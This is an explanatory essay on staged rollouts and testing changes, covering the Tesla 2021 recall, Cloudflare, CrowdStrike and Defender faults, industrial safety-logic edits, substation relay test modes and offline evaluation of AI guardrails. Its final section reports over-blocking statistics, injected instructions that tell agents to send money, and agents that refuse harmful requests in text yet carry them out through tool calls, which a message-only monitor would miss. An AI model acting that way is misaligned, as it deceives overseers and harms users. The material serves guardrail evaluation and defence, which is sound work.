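Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to cars whose drivers had early access to its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" features. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the update could disrupt communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could assign a negative velocity to a nearby vehicle. This could cause a false collision warning or sudden emergency braking, which increases the risk that a following car will hit the Tesla.

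Reports arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla canceled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the affected cars, it turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. Turning off emergency braking removed the risk of false stops, but it left drivers of those cars without automatic braking in a real emergency until the corrected software arrived.

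The early-access group limited the harm to 11,728 cars, but a first stage may need to be large to reveal a fault like this. There were 39 reports, or about one for every 300 cars. If each car had that chance of producing a report, a first group of 100 would have had only a 28% chance of producing any, and Tesla would have needed about 900 cars for a 95% chance. These estimates rely on drivers noticing and reporting the fault, so automatic monitoring might work with a smaller group. A trial on public roads also involves people in other cars, who never agreed to take part.

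By the time Tesla first filed the recall on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had received the correction. The recall still put the fault, its cause and the number of cars on the public record. InsideEVs quotes the regulator's rule that a manufacturer must file a recall if it uses an over-the-air update to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published their investigations after outages that millions of people had noticed, but without the recall, a fault that affected 11,728 computers and produced 39 complaints might never have become public.

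### How the four incidents compare

| Incident | What the company staged | First sign of trouble | How it reversed the change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Sensor code, but not detection rules | Within 78 minutes | Withdrew the rules | About 99% of sensors online after almost 11 days |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Software, but not firewall rules | 3 minutes | Switched off the firewall worldwide | 27 minutes |
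| Cloudflare, 2025 | The larger memory limit, but not the shutdown of the test tool | 3 minutes | Restored the old setting | 25 minutes |
| Tesla, 2021 | Limited the release to early-access drivers | The next morning | Canceled the update, turned off the braking function or restored older software | Correction available after about a day and a half |

The time needed to reverse a change depended more on whether the machines could still receive instructions than on how fast the company noticed the problem. Cloudflare's servers and Tesla's cars could still receive them. CrowdStrike also reversed its change fairly quickly, but many of its customers' computers could no longer download anything. Engineers therefore have the most reason to release a change in stages when it could stop machines from receiving a fix, even if the change looks small.

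Automatic alerts also save little time if people must then find the cause. In both Cloudflare outages, more than 20 minutes passed between the first alert and recovery. A staged release can stop by itself when errors rise, before anyone knows the cause.

### Two faulty Microsoft Defender updates in 2026

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, can receive new detection rules several times a day. In 2026, two of its updates failed in opposite ways.

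On 30 April, Microsoft released a Defender rule that mistook genuine root certificates from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, for malware. Root certificates help a computer decide which websites and programs to trust. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026) reports that Microsoft had added the detections after hearing of compromised certificates, so it had a security reason to move quickly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* reports that on some computers Defender deleted the genuine certificates from the store that Windows relies on. DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), says that Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic. A later update corrected the rule and restored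 the certificates, but SC Media reports that some users had already reinstalled Windows.

A staged release monitored only for crashes would not have revealed this, because the computers kept running. Microsoft could probably have caught it without using customers' machines by testing the new rule on the root certificates Windows already trusts.

The second failure began on 18 August and left Defender unable to finish quick and full scans. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports that administrators first suspected an infection, then found they could reproduce the crash on other machines just by starting a quick scan. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender va in crash durante le scansioni* (2026) lists five faulty versions, and a computer could move from one to another and still crash. Microsoft fixed the fault in a later update. The first stage of a staged rollout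 would have exposed the fault only if some of the computers in that stage ran a scan.

It is less certain that haste caused this failure. CNews' *Microsoft поломала штатный антивирус Windows, пытаясь закрыть в нем опасную «дыру»* (2026) links it to an emergency fix for a vulnerability in Defender, but says Microsoft had not confirmed a connection. It also dates the fix to 19 August, a day after the crashes began, though time zones might explain the difference.

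### Whether urgent protection should wait

Attackers may start using a vulnerability soon after someone publishes it. Graham-Cumming describes a huge rise in attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, shortly after the announcement of a flaw in May 2019. Cloudflare could send out a rule in seconds, which gave customers time to repair their own systems. The company's staged process for software could take hours or days, long enough for an attacker to steal a great deal of data, and such a theft cannot be reversed the way a crashed server can be restarted.

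Bad changes are also rare. Cloudflare made 476 changes to its firewall rules in the 60 days before Graham-Cumming wrote, and one of them caused a global outage. One in 476 probably overstates the usual rate, because the count was prompted by the failure it includes. The company had not had a global outage for six years. If it had made changes at the same pace throughout, the rate would be about one in 17,000, though the pace was probably slower in earlier years.

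These rates allow a rough estimate of the benefit of staging. Early in the outage, a colleague told Graham-Cumming that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic. If the loss stayed at that level for 27 minutes, it was equivalent to a total outage of about 22 minutes. Averaged over all rule changes, that is 2.7 seconds per change at the higher rate and less than a tenth of a second at the lower one. A five-minute stage that always caught such faults would therefore be worthwhile only if five minutes without the new rule harmed customers less than that average outage. During an active attack, it could easily harm them more.

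This is a good argument for keeping a fast route, but it does not justify how CrowdStrike and Cloudflare used theirs. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was in simulate mode, so it would not have blocked any attacks during the delay. CrowdStrike describes its July 2024 update as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new techniques. In December 2025, Cloudflare was already releasing the urgent change in stages, and the change that failed only turned off a test tool. In all three cases, waiting a few minutes would have done customers little or no harm.

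A short first stage would probably also have been enough. CrowdStrike's rule crashed a computer at the next relevant notification, and alerts reached Cloudflare's engineers within three minutes in both outages. Running each change on a small share of machines for ten minutes, with an automatic stop, might have caught all three faults. It would have missed Tesla's fault, which appeared only after a car had gone to sleep and woken up. To catch a fault like that, a company has to wait longer or rely on tests that put the machine through its less common states.

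Companies can also let customers decide how soon to receive new rules. A bank under attack may want an untested rule at once, while a hospital with no sign of attack may prefer to wait an hour. CrowdStrike's new controls make this possible, although many customers will not know enough about a new threat to choose well.

Cloudflare's 2019 policy, which stages routine changes but immediately releases protections against active attacks, is a sensible compromise. It needs technical enforcement, because people under pressure will tend to use the fast route for other changes too. For example, the configuration system could stage every change unless an engineer declares an emergency and a second engineer confirms it.

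The pressure to move quickly is likely to grow. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, as AI tools found bugs faster. It attributes most of the outages to system upgrades that went wrong. Finding flaws faster may create more real emergencies, but it also means more changes. If changes rose eightfold and the same share were bad, there would be eight times as many bad changes to catch.

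## Testing industrial safety logic without letting it act

A company with one reactor cannot use a staged rollout, so its engineers put the changed logic through a series of isolated tests, each with more of the real equipment, and let the logic control the valve only at the end.

Suppose they want to shorten the delay on the pressure trip. The pressure must now stay above 3.75 bar for two seconds before the logic solver closes the shutoff valve. A new calculation shows that if the control valve jams wide open, the pressure could climb from 3.75 bar to the vessel's limit of 5 bar in four seconds. The transmitters take 0.3 seconds to respond, the logic solver 0.2 seconds and the shutoff valve 2 seconds. With the two-second delay, the full response takes 4.5 seconds, so only the relief valve would protect the vessel against such a fast rise. A one-second delay would shorten the response to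 3.5 seconds. The figures are invented so that one small change can be followed through every test.

### Finding out what the change affects

The engineers start with an impact analysis to work out what else the change could affect. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS* recommends one for every change to a safety system, because nobody knows that a change is harmless until the analysis is done. For example, new colors on an operator's screen might seem unrelated to safety but could slow the response to a critical alarm. A competent person or team writes the analysis, and an independent one approves it.

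For the shorter delay, the engineers would look for anything that relies on the old two seconds, such as a maintenance procedure that briefly disturbs the pressure reading. Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* also calls for checking for hazards that could arise during the change and for effects on other functions in the same safety system. The analysis can find conflicts that are documented or that someone remembers, but it will miss a brief pressure surge that nobody has recorded.

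The international standard IEC 61511 requires impact analysis as part of planning any modification. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016), written shortly before the second edition came out, describes other requirements that apply to changing the delay. The safety specification must include the program's time delays, so engineers have to revise it as well as the program. After changing the program, they must validate the whole system by showing that it meets its specification, and carry out a proof test to look for hidden faults. The first edition required only the proof test.

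Full validation is a lot of work when only one number has changed, and practice varies. Goteti ties the amount of retesting to how reliable the safety functions have to be, so in some cases engineers test only the functions that the change affects. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, says most companies test only the code they changed. He thinks they should in theory test everything unless the manufacturer guarantees that loading a program cannot introduce a fault, but he admits that this is difficult with several hundred inputs and outputs. The manufacturers' warnings about online edits support testing everything, since a download can disturb parts of the program that nobody meant to change.

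The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies to have written "management of change" procedures for processes that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The procedures must cover every change except a "replacement in kind", such as a new transmitter of the same type. They would therefore apply to a new time delay in the safety logic. Before making a change, the company must address the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time needed and who must authorize it. The company must also train the workers whose jobs the change affects.

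OSHA also requires a pre-startup safety review if the modification is significant enough to change the plant's official safety information. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, procedures are adequate and staff have finished their training. The Environmental Protection Agency's version, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints, is nearly identical.

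This review is better suited to a plant that is about to start than to one already running. During an online edit, the chemicals are already in the reactor, so the review has no obvious deadline. OSHA also lets a company choose its tests, as long as the company follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". A company could therefore fill in every form correctly and still load a delay of one millisecond.

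### Tests away from the plant

An offline simulation would catch that mistake. The program runs on an ordinary computer that imitates the controller. An engineer enters a pressure that jumps to 4 bar and checks that the command to close the valve follows one second later. The simulation can also expose a timer misplaced in the logic, like the one at Indian Point 3. Engineers can easily repeat the test for hundreds of cases, including a pressure that drops back after 0.9 seconds. But the simulation does not include the real controller's scan time or wiring. It also cannot reveal an error in the specification, so a program with the specified one-second delay will pass even if the reactor needs a delay of half a second.

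Engineers can make the simulation more realistic by replaying recorded plant data. Suppose the pressure rises above 3.75 bar for 1.4 seconds whenever operators switch to the standby feed compressor. These surges were too short to stop the reactor with the old delay, so nobody noticed them, but they would stop it with the new one. Replaying a year of pressure readings would reveal the problem if the plant had recorded them several times a second. An archive with one reading every ten seconds would contain a given surge only about one time in seven, and even then would not show how long it lasted.

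Recorded data also does not change in response to the new logic. If the program closes the valve halfway through the replay, the recorded pressure continues as if the valve were still open. A year of data may contain no real demand on the trip, so engineers have to add an artificial one to check that the trip still acts.

For a new system, the next step is a factory acceptance test, in which engineers run the actual logic solver on simulated signals before shipping it to the site. For a change to an existing system, they can run a similar test on a spare controller. According to Goteti, this testing should find faults such as a 24-volt output card where the design calls for 120 volts, a one-out-of-two vote where the function needs two-out-of-three, and an input with the wrong range.

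Such a test can miss a wrong range setting. Suppose the transmitters measure from 0 to 10 bar, but the input card is set for 0 to 5. The program then reads half the true pressure, so a trip set at 3.75 bar would not act until the pressure reached 7.5 bar, well past the vessel's limit. A technician who calculates the test signal from the transmitter's data sheet will find the error, but one who uses the card's settings will see the trip act at 3.75 bar as expected and pass the test.

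Engineers can also connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the reactor. When the controller closes the simulated valve, the simulated pressure falls, so the engineers can follow the whole sequence from the first rise in pressure to the restart. They can also measure how long the controller takes and see whether the new logic conflicts with other functions. Marszal says the more sophisticated companies keep a test controller, with software that generates large sets of inputs and checks the outputs.

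The result depends on the model of the plant. If the model's valve closes in two seconds but the real one has become stiff and takes three, the trip will pass on the bench at 3.5 seconds and take 4.5 on the reactor, as long as it took before the change.

### Next to the running reactor

Parallel running is shadow mode on separate hardware. The spare controller receives copies of the live transmitter signals, but its output is not connected to the valve. The signals include real electrical noise and every short surge, even those too brief for the plant's archive to record. However, a technician who breaks a signal wire while attaching the spare could stop the reactor.

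For a change as simple as this one, the engineers may not need the spare controller. The ordinary control system has its own pressure reading, so they could have it log how long each rise above 3.75 bar lasts. The new delay would have caused a stop for every rise lasting between one and two seconds. Neither method would reveal the compressor surge if nobody switched compressors during the trial, or show whether the valve closes.

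Some designs let engineers switch over one channel at a time, which works if each of the three channels has its own timer before the vote. When they change the first channel to one second, a shutdown still needs a second vote, which comes only after two seconds. If the compressor surge occurs before the second change, only the first channel votes for a stop, an alarm reports the disagreement and the reactor keeps running. The effective delay drops to one second only when they change the second channel, so that step carries the main risk of an unintended shutdown. It makes sense to wait between the two changes until operators have switched compressors at least once.

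The same vote can also hide the opposite mistake. If the edit leaves the first channel unable to vote, the reactor runs normally, but both remaining channels must now work for the trip to act. The engineers therefore need to test the changed channel before editing the next one. If the program has a single timer after the vote, they cannot make the change one channel at a time.

Goteti recommends that the final check ideally simulate high pressure at the sensing device, instead of sending an electronic signal from the transmitter. This tests the whole path, including the transmitter's range and the valve's speed. Technicians should also check how the function resets and what happens when they bypass a transmitter or one fails. But closing the valve stops the reactor, so the complete test has to wait for a planned stop. While the reactor is running, technicians must block the output and test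 everything up to that point, so they would not discover the stiff valve.

The engineers should also keep an approved copy of the old program in case they need to restore it; the technician at Indian Point had only an uncontrolled copy. However, restoring the old program is itself an online edit and can disturb the controller's memory like any other. In this case it would also bring back a delay that is known to be too long. If the new delay causes needless stops, it might be better to partly close a hand valve in the feed line, so that the pressure can no longer climb to 5 bar in four seconds.

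### Isolation by message in a digital substation

Power companies test relays in substations that are carrying current, so they have well-developed methods for isolating a relay. In a conventional substation, a technician inserts a test blade into a switch on the relay's panel. The blade opens the circuit between the relay and the breaker's trip coil, and the technician can see the gap. In a digital substation, relays send each other trip commands as network messages, so there is no wire to open.

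The standard for these networks, IEC 61850, provides five modes instead. *A Practical Guide to Substation Testing Using IEC 61850 Mode and Behavior* (Hernández, Whitesell and Leggett Wyszczelski, 2020) describes what a relay does in each mode under the standard's second edition. A relay operates a breaker through switches called output contacts.

| Mode | Processes ordinary messages | Processes messages marked as test | Operates its output contacts |
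|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocked | Yes | No | No |
| Test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test/blocked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Off | No | No | No |

The name "test" is misleading, because a relay in that mode can still open a live breaker. Protecta's *Modes of the device* confirms this for another manufacturer's relays. A technician who doesn't want the relay to operate the breaker needs "test/blocked" mode. A GE relay's *Commissioning Instructions* call one of the settings "Contacts Blocked", which is a clearer name.

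A separate simulation flag marks messages that come from test equipment. Abetz's *Optional use of IEC 61850 test modes in substations* explains how to use it with two relays, where relay A normally sends a trip command to relay B. The technician puts B into test/blocked mode and sets it to accept simulated messages. The test equipment then sends a copy of A's trip command with the simulation flag set. B runs its logic on the copy instead of the real message. The logic produces a trip signal, but B's contacts stay open. Any messages that B sends carry a test mark, so relays in "on" mode treat them as invalid. Relay A and the rest of the substation's protection keep working throughout.

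Once B has accepted a simulated message, it ignores the real one until someone turns simulation off, even if the test equipment has stopped sending. This prevents B from reacting to live data while the technician sets up the next test. But if the technician forgets to turn simulation off, B will also ignore a real trip command from A.

Blocking only part of a relay can fail too. Abetz, an engineer at Siemens, warns that a blocked function does not mark its results as blocked. If the technician blocks only the function that detects a fault, a later function can receive its result and operate the breaker. Blocking the whole relay avoids this.

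Many older relays are still in service, and they are a further problem because the standard's first edition described the modes so vaguely that manufacturers implemented them differently. That edition used the word "test" for what the second edition calls simulation. Hernández and colleagues also point out that common control protocols such as DNP3 and Modbus cannot change a relay's mode. Mexico's state power company, CFE, and other utilities therefore wrote their own test logic, in which a push button or switch sets a bit that blocks the relay's contacts and turns on a warning light. This logic works with relays built to either edition, but engineers have to program it into every relay, and each copy could contain a mistake.

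Digital isolation has one clear advantage over wires. Relays send messages continually, so the receiving relay can report a broken connection within seconds, whereas a broken trip wire may go unnoticed until a test or a real fault.

### Testing both ends of a line

Many power lines have a relay at each end, and the two must work together to determine whether a fault lies between them. Testing each relay alone does not show whether they do this correctly. In a back-to-back test, engineers connect both relays in a laboratory and simulate faults on an imaginary line. Some of the companies that FERC and NERC surveyed did this for lines they shared with a neighboring company and before installing an unfamiliar model or firmware version. One company tested its proposed settings on relays of the same model before installation and used the results to plan its site tests.

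The laboratory connection is short and clean, so a back-to-back test can reveal incompatible settings but not a slow or faulty communication link between the real substations. To check that link, crews run an end-to-end test with test equipment at each substation. Satellite clocks synchronize the equipment so that both relays receive the simulated fault at the same moment. FERC and NERC recommend this test for every scheme that depends on communication, because communication failures are among the three leading causes of misoperations. One company skipped the test for an older type of scheme when it owned both ends of the line, which may help with matching the settings but doesn't prevent or reveal problems with the link.

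Both tests usually inject signals directly into the relay, so neither reveals a wrong ratio in the current transformers that normally feed it. To find such an error, one company sends current through the transformers while the line is out of service. Others compare the relay's readings with the expected values once the line is carrying load. A company that left out this last check missed a defect, and the relay later operated wrongly and made a disturbance worse. After that failure, NERC recommended a new standard on commissioning in 2011.

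### Bypasses and the isolation log

All of this testing can leave protection out of action for a time. If technicians bypass the whole pressure trip for eight hours once a year, it is unavailable for 8 of 8,760 hours, which adds about 0.0009 to its average probability of failing on demand. That is about 17 times the figure from Goteti's formula for hidden hardware faults, which gives about 0.00005 for a good logic solver that nobody has tested for ten years. (He prints 0.00011, apparently because he forgot to halve the result.)

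The eight-hour repair time may also be too short. Derbyshire notes that companies often assume eight hours when repairs actually take longer, and the second edition of IEC 61511 calls for keeping spare parts in stock for this reason. If a part takes three days to arrive, the addition rises to 0.008.

A forgotten bypass is rarer than a planned one but lasts longer. Suppose technicians forget to remove one bypass in 500, and it remains for six months on average before a test reveals it. With one bypass a year, this adds 0.001 to the average fraction of time the safety function is bypassed, slightly more than the planned eight hours add. Halving the chance of forgetting would then help about as much as halving the time the work takes.

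Derbyshire reports that the second edition now also requires the company to set a maximum time for each bypass and to keep the process safe by other means while it is in place. Often, an operator watches the pressure, ready to close a valve by hand. That may be adequate for a slow process, but nobody could react dependably when the pressure can reach the vessel's limit in four seconds. On this reactor, the company would have to lower the pressure or restrict the feed. The standard also requires alarms and manual shutdown controls to keep working during a bypass. According to Kenexis, alarm-design specialists object to this because operators then receive alarms they are not supposed to act on.

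Crews keep an isolation log so that they don't forget anything. FERC and NERC want it to record every test switch, temporary jumper wire and shorting block moved, who moved it and when, and when the equipment returned to normal. An entry without a return time means something is still out of place. On the reactor, the log would list every bypass, forced signal and disconnected output. One company in the survey required a log only for high-risk sites or tasks.

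Because people can forget to log an item, some companies hang a tag at each switch they move and have a second person check the equipment. FERC and NERC also recommend a final walk-through inspection with a checklist, but only a few companies in the survey used one. A digital substation may have no switch or jumper to inspect, so the inspection should include the mode settings on the screen and any status lights. An ABB relay's *Application manual*, for example, describes a light that flashes when a function is off or blocked.

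### Online edit or planned outage

After these tests, the engineers still have to decide whether to load the new delay now or wait for the next planned stop. In some plants, the type of controller determines the answer. IEC 61511 requires that a fault in the programming computer not interfere with the safety functions, and Marszal explains that this may mean disconnecting the computer while the process runs. Manufacturers of the most highly certified controllers generally allow owners to leave it connected, and some allow online edits. The safety manuals for several well-known controllers with a lower certification forbid even connecting it. Marszal says that companies ignore this rule "all the time".

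The strongest reason to wait for a shutdown before changing safety logic is that an error then cannot stop a running plant. Technicians can also test the whole function, from the sensor to the closed valve, without a bypass. Waiting also avoids a security risk. Marszal describes an attack on a Middle Eastern plant in which malware on the programming computer altered the code on its way to the safety controller. The controller's checks detected the mismatch, but a cheaper controller might not have had those checks.

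During an outage, engineers may load several months of changes at once while the owner is eager to restart. If the plant then behaves strangely, they will have trouble telling which change is responsible. An online edit can be a single change, made on a quiet day while the people who tested it watch.

Waiting also leaves the existing fault in place. Suppose the control valve jams wide open once in ten years, the next outage is six months away, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The chance that the vessel bursts before the outage is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. If one online edit in 200 stops the plant, editing now is better if a burst vessel is more than ten times as bad as a shutdown, which it surely is. If the change only made the trip less of a nuisance, waiting would be better because it would not endanger anyone. Restricting the feed until the outage could be better than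 either editing now or simply waiting, if the company can accept the lost production.

Some controllers have a physical switch that must be in the right position before they accept a new program. The switch protects well against remote attacks, but someone has to go to the controller to turn it. Marszal knows of gas fields where controllers are up to an hour's drive away and the gas contains 10% to 20% hydrogen sulfide, at least a thousand times the 100 parts per million he considers immediately dangerous. In his experience, owners increasingly consider the journey more dangerous than a well-secured remote connection. For a plant where the controller is a minute's walk from the office, he would lean toward leaving the switch locked.

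### Automatic tests and how many faults they find

Nuclear engineers are trying to reduce the need for bypasses by building the test into the protection system. Jhee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic for Plant Protection*, designed such a test for reactor trips whose limits move with the plant's condition. At set intervals, the test logic reads the current value and the trip limit, and calculates an input that should cause a trip:

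test input = current value + margin to the limit × exceedance factor

With the chemical reactor at 3 bar, a margin of 0.75 bar and a factor of 1.2, the test input would be 3 + 1.2 × 0.75 = 3.9 bar. The protection logic processes this input, and the test logic compares the output with the expected trip and reports a pass or failure. A tag on the test signal keeps the resulting trip from reaching the vote, much as the test mark does between relays. Earlier automatic systems generally had to bypass the channel during the test.

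So far, the researchers have tried the design only in simulation, with a simple stand-in for the protection logic. The test logic went through all its steps as intended, but a trial with a stand-in does not show how many real faults the test would catch. The researchers leave that question to future work, along with response time and the reliability of the isolation. The comparison also covers only whether a trip occurs. Unless the test logic times the response, it would pass a two-second delay where the specification calls for one second.

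The other evidence for these tests has a similar gap. Goteti, Derbyshire, and FERC and NERC explain which faults a test should find, but none of them planted errors in safety logic and counted how many the tests caught. They also do not compare shutdown rates at plants that use the tests with rates at plants that do not. FERC came closest by estimating, in hindsight, the share of misoperations whose causes good commissioning could have detected.

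An experiment with planted errors would be fairly easy to run on a spare controller. One engineer could put 50 different mistakes into copies of the program, and a second team could test each copy without knowing what was wrong. If the team found 45, its true detection rate for mistakes of that kind would probably lie between 78% and 97%. The weak point would be the choice of mistakes, because people tend to invent errors they already know how to look for. Drawing the mistakes from incident reports would help reduce that bias.

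Comparing shutdown rates would be much harder. If one untested edit in 200 stops a plant and testing halves that rate, a study would need more than 9,000 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four edits per plant per year, that is over 2,300 years of plant operation in each group.

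## Offline experiments on AI guardrails

A plant may make only a few online edits a year, but a developer can run a changed AI guardrail on thousands of stored requests in an afternoon while the old version keeps protecting the live service. It is harder to tell which decisions are right, because a guardrail has no exact specification. The developer therefore needs cases that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless.

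### Counting the decisions that flip

Labelled cases can include dangerous requests that users rarely make. Developers also replay stored traffic, which better reflects what people ordinarily ask but is usually unlabelled. Reviewers can save time by reading only the requests on which the two versions of the guardrail disagree.

The developer should set each version's cutoff before the comparison, using cases that are not in the test set. A cutoff chosen afterwards will fit the quirks of the test set and make the new version look better than it is.

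Suppose the developer runs both versions on 200 harmful and 800 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| Requests | Both block | Both allow | Only the new version blocks | Only the old version blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful | 154 | 18 | 22 | 6 |
| 800 harmless | 12 | 764 | 20 | 4 |

Each version judges 944 of the 1,000 requests correctly, an accuracy of 94.4%. But the new version blocks 32 harmless requests where the old one blocked 16, which doubles the false block rate from 2% to 4%. Accuracy doesn't change because the new version also catches 16 more harmful requests. On live traffic, where nearly every request is harmless, the new version would make almost twice as many mistakes.

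Counting flips also helps rule out chance. The versions disagree on 24 harmless requests, and 20 of those are new blocks. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in 650 comparisons. Reviewers should read the six harmful requests that only the old version caught, since the misses may share a cause, such as a language missing from the new training data.

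Repairing the test program can also flip decisions. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process video, reports that fixing a fault in the test program changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, while accuracy moved by only 0.2 points. A developer who updates the guardrail and the test program together cannot tell which change caused a flip.

### Permitted requests gained and lost

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual requests across changes to agent guardrails. In each scenario, the agent proposes the same action, but the evidence that it is permitted varies. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. The test set has 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases.

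In one comparison, the researchers replaced a prompt that asked a language model reviewer for a single decision with one that asked for reasons and evidence in a fixed format. The reviewer then approved 13 permitted requests that it had previously stopped, but it stopped two that it had previously approved, a delegated refund and a handoff between clinicians. Approvals of permitted requests rose by 11 overall, but a clinic that relied on the handoff would be worse off.

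Some decisions flip even when nothing has been changed. With the old prompt and a setting that adds randomness to the model's answers, the same reviewer approved 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 permitted requests in three runs. A developer should therefore run the old version several times and compare the results before attributing a flip to the new version. A pressure trip doesn't need this check, because the same readings normally produce the same decision.

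Jing and colleagues also tested letting a second reviewer veto the first, using 1,215 requests from public examples of two access-control programs that compute the right answer exactly. The stronger reviewer wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of 767 permitted ones. Adding a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but vetoed 171 permitted requests. This is the same one-out-of-two vote used in the reactor, and it has the same drawback. On this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong veto.

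Jing and colleagues propose three conditions for accepting a change. The new guardrail must block a set of forbidden actions, return usable decisions, and still allow every request on a list that the developer fixed in advance. If it blocks a request on the list, the change is rejected, even if the guardrail improves elsewhere. This test is stricter than comparing totals, and it suits routine work that a company cannot interrupt. However, it does not protect permitted requests that nobody thought to list.

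### Who refused the request

The condition about usable decisions comes from a misleading result in the same experiments. One version of the reviewer let through none of the 80 forbidden actions, but it had correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it could not read the model's replies. The same fault helped to stop 70 of the 80 permitted requests. The guardrail was failing closed, so the number of actions it prevented overstated how well it judged them.

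A test can also count the guarded model's own refusals as the guardrail's blocks, since most chatbots are trained to decline some requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe a simple way to separate the two. Their guardrail replaces a blocked answer with a fixed sentence, so they count its blocks by searching for exactly that sentence. Searching for similar wording would also match some of the model's refusals, which often resemble the guardrail's. A language model then identifies the guarded model's refusals among the remaining answers.

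For example, suppose a chatbot refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests both before and after a guardrail update. Before the update, the guardrail blocked 50 and the model refused 20. Afterwards, the guardrail blocks 30 and the model refuses 40. The guardrail has become much weaker, but the total does not show it. If the company later installs a model that refuses less often, more harmful requests will get through. Developers also need to count guardrail blocks and model refusals separately for harmless requests, or they may loosen a guardrail to fix refusals that the model is causing.

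The separate counts still don't measure what the guardrail adds, because a blocked request never reaches the model, which might have refused it anyway. So Zhang and colleagues also run the requests without a guardrail.

### From text to agent actions

A guardrail that performs well on one kind of material can do much worse on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe. On a curated set of 60 proposed tool calls, it caught 85% of the policy violations and blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public test for agents, it caught only 54% of the injected instructions, which are planted in something the agent reads, such as an email that tells it to send money to a stranger. Its false block rate on that test was 10%.

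AgentDojo's set has only 35 such instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the difference between text and actions, because the higher score came from tool calls written out as text and the lower one from bare instructions without the agent's earlier steps. Ray attributes the result to Llama Guard's categories, which describe harmful content and only partly overlap with what an agent's policy forbids. Jing and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a guardrail with fixed content categories allowed all 80 permitted actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Such categories don't separate a bank transfer the customer asked for from one they didn't, because neither contains offensive or dangerous words.

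The guardrail therefore has to receive and use information about who gave the instruction. Ray took 123 tool calls and presented each one twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from untrusted text that the agent had read. A mid-sized language model gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A smaller one did so in only 15 and scored the two versions equally in the rest. An ordinary set of labelled sentences would not test this ability.

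A guarded model may refuse a request in text and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found 219 cases in which a model refused a harmful request in text but carried it out through a tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, reports that in some settings the models went ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages could therefore record a refusal even when the agent carries out the request.

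*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an agent's recorded tasks with the stored results of each tool call to compare model versions without touching live systems. Developers can replay tasks this way to test a new guardrail, but once it blocks a step that the old one allowed, the rest of the recording no longer applies, as with the recorded pressures on the reactor.

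To study what an agent does after a guardrail blocks a tool call, Ray ran one through 949 simulated tasks that contained injected instructions. The strictest guardrail reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In one group of 560 tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, so blocking 85% of the calls there brought no measurable benefit. In a separate run of 389 paired tasks, the same guardrail prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was present. A lighter guardrail prevented 29 attacks and led to 22 new ones. An agent can try a different step when one is blocked, and some of those steps led to a different attack.

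Small test sets also make it difficult to choose a cutoff. Ray used a standard method that sorts the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share δ of future violations, it places the cutoff at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. With half of the AgentDojo violations, n is 17. If δ is 5%, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No cutoff qualifies, so the method blocks everything, as it did for all 23 models that Ray tested. Setting a cutoff at this δ requires at least 19 violations. If δ is 10%, the position is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation sets the cutoff. One of the better models then wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

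### Constitutional classifiers and their successor

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published refusal rates and compute requirements for two generations of guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The company wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics, called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it for two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it.

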